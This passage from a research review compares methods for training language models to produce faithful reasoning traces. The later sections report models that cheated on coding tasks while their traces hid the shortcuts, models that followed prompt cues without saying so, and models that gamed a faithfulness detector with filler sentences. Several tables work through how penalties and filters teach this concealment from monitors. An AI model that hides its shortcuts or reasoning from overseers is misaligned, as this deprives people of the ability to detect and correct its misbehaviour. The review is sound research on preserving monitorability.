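L = −R log π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>+</sub> | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>−</sub> | x))

where the weight R depends on whether the trace helps or misleads the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone. The first term is weighted SFT. The second penalizes the bad trace, but as written it has almost no effect on a long one, whose total probability is already close to zero. It has more force if the training code applies it token by token. Otherwise, the method is close to SFT on rewritten traces.

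Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and measured how well a monitor could tell from the trace whether a cue had changed the answer. On SNLI, a test of simple logical inference, the monitor caught 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% after, with false alarms below 3%. The model still followed the cues, as the researchers intended. In one example, it argues that eating a husband's donut was wrong, then writes that it will adjust its answer to match the user's opinion.

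The score used to compare counterfactual simulation training with several baselines was the geometric mean of two rates: how often the monitor catches a real influence and how often it correctly finds none. Qwen3-235B scored 25 points lower when it was only prompted for faithful traces than when it was trained with the method. Giving gpt-oss-120b more room to reason barely raised its score. Verbalization fine-tuning, an earlier method, also trains on rewritten traces, but only on ones where the monitor had missed an influence. It gained 5 points, compared with 27 for counterfactual simulation training.

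The reward-based baseline left out the rewriting, drew eight attempts per question and used the simulator's success as the reward. It took more than ten hours to reach the score that training with rewriting reached in two. On kinds of cue that the model hadn't trained on, the baseline levelled off at about 67%, compared with 81% with rewriting. Its traces also grew from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged. The baseline probably learned more slowly and scored lower because a model that almost never mentions a cue gives the reward few examples to reinforce, and rewriting supplies those examples.

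The gains were fairly narrow. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts also tried more general changes to the question, such as asking for the least instead of the most. The simulator's predictions improved by about two points, and on two of the four datasets the improvement came from more consistent answers rather than more informative traces. Training on one kind of change didn't help with the other.

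### Why the results disagree

Two imaginary traces help show how the tests differ. Trace A is sound, but the model already had the answer and didn't use the steps. Trace B is unsound, but the model's answer depends on it.

| Test | Sound but unused Trace A | Unsound but used Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, CIR | low | high |
| Yu and colleagues, SR | high | high |
| Sun and colleagues, added mistake | low | high |
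| Hong and colleagues, multiplication | low | high |
| Hase and Potts, simulator | high if no cue changed the answer | high if no cue changed the answer |
| Mohammadi and colleagues, reference solution | high | low |

Mohammadi's test ranks the two traces in the opposite order from most of the other tests, so GRPO's win on it doesn't contradict GRPO's poor results in Hong's experiments. The win is better evidence that GRPO made the solutions look more like good solutions.

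Tests of whether an answer depends on its trace can give different results for the same trace. Suppose a model can answer £16 without a trace but still follows its written steps when they are there. Cutting the trace short leaves the answer at £16, so CIR is low. Changing "12 ÷ 3 = 4" to "12 ÷ 3 = 5" changes the answer to £20, so the trace passes the added-mistake test. Jia and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. One model's traces reported the hint's influence 89% of the time and the other's 54%, according to four language models acting as judges. A measure based on hiding the trace from the model ranked the two in the wrong order, while one based on gradients ranked them correctly.

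Sun's result and Hong's are harder to reconcile, because both compare a form of SFT with DPO using tests of faithfulness. DPO does slightly better in Sun's experiments. In Hong's, it does better on hints, worse on two-hop questions and equally well on multiplication. Sun's team gave both methods the same preferred traces and Hong's didn't, so Sun's comparison better isolates the effect of the loss. Adding rejected traces probably helps a little on average, by an amount that depends on the task.

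The findings are more consistent about what to reward. When Hong and colleagues ran DPO with a reward for accuracy alone, CIA stayed near its starting value or fell below it. When they also rewarded agreement between trace and internal state, CIA rose by about 0.09 on average, which is more than the average gap between any two of the three training methods. Yu's results on 40 tasks and Jia's results with hints also show that rewarding right answers does not reliably produce traces that the model uses or that mention what influenced it. The traces improved when researchers selected for those properties, supplied good examples or changed the update.

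### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive comparison would use the same labels for every method. Researchers could have two open models from different families write 16 attempts per question, some with a cue in the prompt. Each attempt would get one faithfulness score, based on whether the answer changes accordingly when researchers edit the steps and whether the trace correctly reports the cue's effect. They would then train one copy of each model by SFT on the best attempts, another by DPO on the best and worst, and a third by GRPO with the same score as its reward. All three would get fresh samples equally often, the same compute and the same hyperparameter search. A fourth copy would train by GRPO on accuracy alone, and a fifth by SFT on rewritten traces.

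The model should be able to answer only half of the questions without a trace. The final test would use every measure in the table and new kinds of cue, including cues against an answer. People would also check the steps for errors. If SFT, DPO and GRPO scored similarly and the accuracy-only copy scored worse, the choice of reward would explain most of the published differences. If GRPO still scored worst with equal tuning, the likely cause would be the shortage of honest traces to reinforce, and starting GRPO from the fifth copy would test that.

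## What happens when the trace itself is rewarded?

Some researchers reward the trace as well as the answer, for example with process rewards in mathematics or the two scores that Yu's team added to the reward. But most requests to a language model have no steps that a program can check, so another model has to score the trace, which can lead to reward hacking.

### A judge with a checklist

Two answers to a request for advice can be equally good even though only one trace considered the user's budget. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, designed the Thinking Checklist Reward (TCR) to tell such traces apart:

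1. Before training, GPT-4o reads a preferred and a rejected response to each question and lists the considerations that made the preferred one better.
2. During training, a judge model reads each new trace and gives it 2 to 10 points for each item on the list.
3. The average, s, becomes a checklist score, c = max((s − 6)/4, 0), so a merely adequate trace earns nothing.
4. The algorithm subtracts the part of c that the quality of the response already predicts:

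surplus = max(c − α r<sub>out</sub>, 0)

Here r<sub>out</sub> is a reward model's score for the final response, between 0 and 1, and α is a running average of c/r<sub>out</sub>. The full reward is

(1 − λ<sub>f</sub>) r<sub>out</sub> + λ<sub>f</sub> r<sub>format</sub> + λ · surplus

where r<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise, and the two λs are fixed weights.

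α times the response score is subtracted from c because checklist scores and response scores are correlated (at 0.46 to 0.50), so adding all of c would partly reward the same quality twice. Oddly, this gives a good trace a larger bonus when it leads to a worse response. Suppose a trace averages 9 points, which makes c 0.75, and α is 0.6. The surplus is 0.45 with a response score of 0.5, but only 0.15 with a perfect response. The response's own score outweighs this difference if λ is small.

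Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters using DAPO, with and without TCR, and had GPT-4.1 compare the responses on three sets of prompts. They scored each comparison between methods as the percentage of responses won less the percentage lost. TCR beat plain DAPO by 7.7 to 10.9 points and DPO by 9.2 to 16.3. The full version of TCR also beat a version without its subtraction step, by 1.7 to 8.8 points. The three sets contain 480 prompts in total, so each margin has a standard error of roughly 4.5 points, and the agreement across five models is better evidence than any single margin.

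Part of the lead over DAPO may come from the preference pairs, which were used to create the checklists but not DAPO's reward. These comparisons also cover only the final responses, so they don't show whether the traces improved. A trace might score well for mentioning the user's budget even if it then ignores it.

### A score for the structure of an argument

Kim and Yang (2026) score traces without a judge or a reference answer. Their metric is also called TRACE, but it has nothing to do with the database agent of the same name. It uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, in which evidence supports a claim by way of a "warrant" that connects the two. A small classifier labels each sentence of the trace by its role, such as claim, evidence, warrant, qualifier (an expression of doubt) or monitoring (the model checking itself). The score is

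TRACE = 0.7V + 0.3C, with C = ½ [(good − bad)/total + 1]

V is the average match between each sentence's labels and a list of approved labels. A plain claim scores 1, and a claim with a qualifier scores 0.5. C depends on the transitions between neighbouring sentences. Evidence followed by a claim is a good transition, and monitoring followed by a qualifier is a bad one.

The score doesn't depend on whether anything in the trace is true. Trace C, which is wrong, consists of a calculation, 12 × 4 = 48, and a conclusion, £48. If the classifier labels these as evidence and claim, V and C are both 1, and so is the total. The lucky Trace B scores the same. Inserting "Wait, let me check that" between the two sentences of either trace would lower V to 0.67, C to 0.75 and the total to 0.69, although checking is one of the things that make long traces useful.

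Across seven models and 39 tests, average TRACE scores had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy. That figure is somewhat inflated, because Kim and Yang tried every possible set of good and bad transitions and kept the one with the highest correlation. Harder questions may also produce more hesitation and more wrong answers.

They then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, with the reward

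2 · (1 if the answer is right) + TRACE + (2/π) arctan(0.2N)

where N is the number of sentences in the trace.

| Reward | GSM8K (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.8 | 55.8 |
| Accuracy and length | 77.9 | 57.9 |
| Accuracy, length and TRACE | 84.7 | 59.9 |

The gain of nearly seven points on GSM8K is too large to be sampling error in the test, but the comparison has no run with accuracy as the only reward. The length bonus may have lowered the baseline's accuracy. If all four attempts at a question are right and have 30, 35, 40 and 45 sentences, their rewards differ by at most 0.035. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the shortest gets an advantage of −1.46 and the longest +1.22. On questions that the model always solves, the baseline therefore trains it only to write more. With TRACE in the reward, structure usually matters more than length on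 such questions.

Kim and Yang also report results without the accuracy reward. When TRACE was the only reward, the traces collapsed to a single claim with minimal evidence and no expressions of doubt. This follows from the formula, since two well-labelled sentences already earn the maximum. With TRACE and the length bonus, the model wrote long, well-structured reasoning that was factually irrelevant. Adding the accuracy reward reduced both problems. The accuracy reward can't rule out well-structured but unsound traces that end in the right answer, and Kim and Yang report only accuracy for the trained models.

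### A detector of unsupported statements

If a question comes with a passage that contains the answer, a program can check whether the passage supports each sentence of the trace. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls this support faithfulness, which is different from reporting how the model reached its answer. Before training, the passage supported 67% of the answers a small distilled model gave to questions about news articles, but only 6% of its traces had no unsupported sentences.

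The method, FaithRL, gives −1 to every token of the trace if the answer is wrong. If the answer is right, each sentence gets its own reward, which starts at +1 if a detector finds the sentence supported and is −1 otherwise. FaithRL also cuts a trace at its first unsupported sentence and has the model continue again from there. Both versions enter the GRPO group. Their shared opening gets the average of their two rewards, while training pushes the probabilities of the two endings apart, much as in a step-level preference pair.

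Nie and colleagues trained three small models on 8,000 examples. The table shows averages over five tests. Accuracy measures word overlap with the correct answer, and the second figure is the share of answers that the passage supports.

| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 / 66.2 | 60.2 / 81.3 | 69.3 / 90.1 |
| SFT | 47.3 / 69.7 | 61.3 / 82.3 | 69.0 / 91.1 |
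| Distillation | 51.9 / 73.1 | 61.1 / 81.6 | 66.9 / 91.3 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 38.7 / 77.3 | 63.7 / 80.0 | 69.9 / 81.8 |
| FSPO, an earlier step-level method | 54.2 / 69.5 | 61.5 / 81.7 | 69.5 / 90.2 |
| FaithRL | 62.3 / 79.8 | 65.1 / 83.5 | 73.7 / 91.5 |

The reported gains over the best baseline average 7.29% in accuracy and 1.73% in support. These seem to be relative gains, because the averages in the table differ by only about 4.4 and 1.3 points.

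The traces also improved. Among responses with correct answers, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the distilled model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. The model that judged these sentences was not the detector used in training, so the gain does not come only from exploiting the detector's errors. Under GRPO with an outcome reward, by contrast, answers became better supported during training while traces became worse.

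Unsupported sentences in a trace can matter even when the answer is right. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the misreadings in such traces. The passage supported 41% of the distilled model's answers to these questions before training, 43% after SFT, 53% after GRPO and 66% after FaithRL.

The model also learned to game this reward by writing sentences that were supported but added nothing, so Nie and colleagues penalized sentences that closely resembled an earlier one. The penalty is 0.2 points for the first repetition and 1 point, the whole reward, for the fifth. Removing this penalty lowered the distilled model's accuracy by only 1.2 points. Removing the second attempts lowered accuracy by 8 points and support by 12.6, which left support about where it had been before training. Much of FaithRL's benefit therefore comes from contrasting two continuations rather than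 from scoring individual sentences.

### A penalty on the written reasoning

All three methods reward the trace for containing something good. Penalizing a trace for revealing something bad is riskier, because the model can avoid the penalty by leaving out the evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

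During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, while open ones fell only from 89 to 80. So the 61% drop mostly reflects a change in how much the model wrote about shortcuts. Someone who judged the run by its traces would have seen a large improvement even though the behavior got worse.

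An outcome reward alone can also lead a model to take shortcuts that its trace doesn't mention, as the experiments with hints showed. Jia and colleagues also trained models to repair faulty code and rewarded them for passing tests that the models could see. They were looking for cases where the model writes a table of the expected outputs while its trace describes a real search for the bug. Google's researchers could separate the effect of the outcome reward from that of the penalty on the trace because they had a comparable run in which the trace was no longer visible to the grader. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

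It is still one small run, and other models may react differently. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their traces when asked to, which could make hiding easier to learn. But OpenAI's researchers had seen the same pattern in 2025, when Baker and colleagues used a monitor to penalize a coding agent whenever its trace revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the agent still cheated, but its traces no longer revealed the intention.

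### When the two rewards conflict

For example, suppose a GRPO group has four attempts at a coding task. An attempt gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests, and a monitor subtracts 0.5 if the trace mentions a shortcut. One attempt is honest and fails, two take a shortcut and mention it in the trace, and one takes a shortcut without mentioning it.

| Attempt | Advantage without the penalty | Advantage with the penalty |
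|---|---|---|
| Honest, fails the tests | −1.73 | −1.41 |
| Open shortcut (two attempts) | +0.58 | 0 |
| Silent shortcut | +0.58 | +1.41 |

The penalty stops training from reinforcing open shortcuts, but it more than doubles the push towards the silent one. A larger penalty would make open shortcuts less likely, but a silent shortcut would still earn the same full reward as an honest solution that works. The two rewards conflict because taking the shortcut raises the answer reward and describing it honestly lowers the trace reward. Only a better check on the code itself would remove this conflict.

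No such conflict arises when the trace reward favors something that also helps with the answer. Reading the passage correctly helps a model answer questions about it, which may be why FaithRL improved both. Hase and Potts trained models to report the influence of cues but left them free to follow the cues, so the models could report honestly without changing their answers. The structure score is an intermediate case because it favors neither right nor wrong answers, so when Kim and Yang used it without an accuracy reward, nothing kept the reasoning relevant.

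### Choosing traces by their scores

Supervised and contrastive training also have this problem if developers use the same kind of score to select traces. Suppose a model passes a set of coding tasks with 50 honest solutions, 44 shortcuts that its traces mention and 6 that they don't, and a filter removes every trace that mentions a shortcut. The training set then has 50 honest solutions and 6 unmentioned shortcuts. A model that reproduces this mixture takes far fewer shortcuts than before, but its traces don't mention any of them.

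Repeated rounds of sampling and filtering make silent shortcuts more common. If honest attempts pass half the time and silent shortcuts always pass, the ratio of silent shortcuts to honest solutions doubles each round, and the silent share of the training set goes from 11% to 19%, then 32%, then 49%. A single round has a limited effect on the trace, because choosing the best of 16 attempts can make any kind of trace at most 16 times as common. Reward-based training repeats the selection at every step, so it has no such limit.

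DPO can teach a model to hide its shortcuts if the preferred trace takes a shortcut silently and the rejected one admits to the same shortcut. The admission is then the main difference between them, so training will directly penalize it. Developers can avoid this by labelling the pairs from the code alone. SFT on traces by people or another model is safer in one respect, since the student's own shortcuts are never scored and training never rewards hiding them. But if a filter removes the teacher's admissions and keeps its silent shortcuts, the student would still learn to take shortcuts silently.

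These are predictions based on how the methods work. In the nearest experiments, Sun, Wang and colleagues, and separately Hong's team, chose traces for SFT and DPO by faithfulness scores. Training on one of Sun's metrics often worsened another, so selection can distort a trace even without a reward. But neither team penalized admissions of shortcuts. A direct test would start from the same model each time, apply Google's accidental penalty as a filter for SFT, a label for DPO and a reward for GRPO, and after each round count the shortcuts the model takes without admitting them.

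### Keeping the trace out of the reward

The need to monitor traces gives developers a reason to be cautious about rewarding them, even where the reward raises accuracy. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from many organisations, argues that reading traces offers a way to catch an intention to misbehave, but that this opportunity may be fragile. It asks developers to consider how their training decisions affect it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening in the models it tests before release.

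Google responds by not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning. Jia and colleagues go further, also without scoring the trace. Besides the method from their hint experiments, they tried blocking the part of the gradient that flows directly from the answer back to the question, and disturbing the model's internal representation of the question during the update. In the code-repair task, these changes made shortcuts more visible in the traces. The model gets the same reward whether or not it mentions a shortcut.
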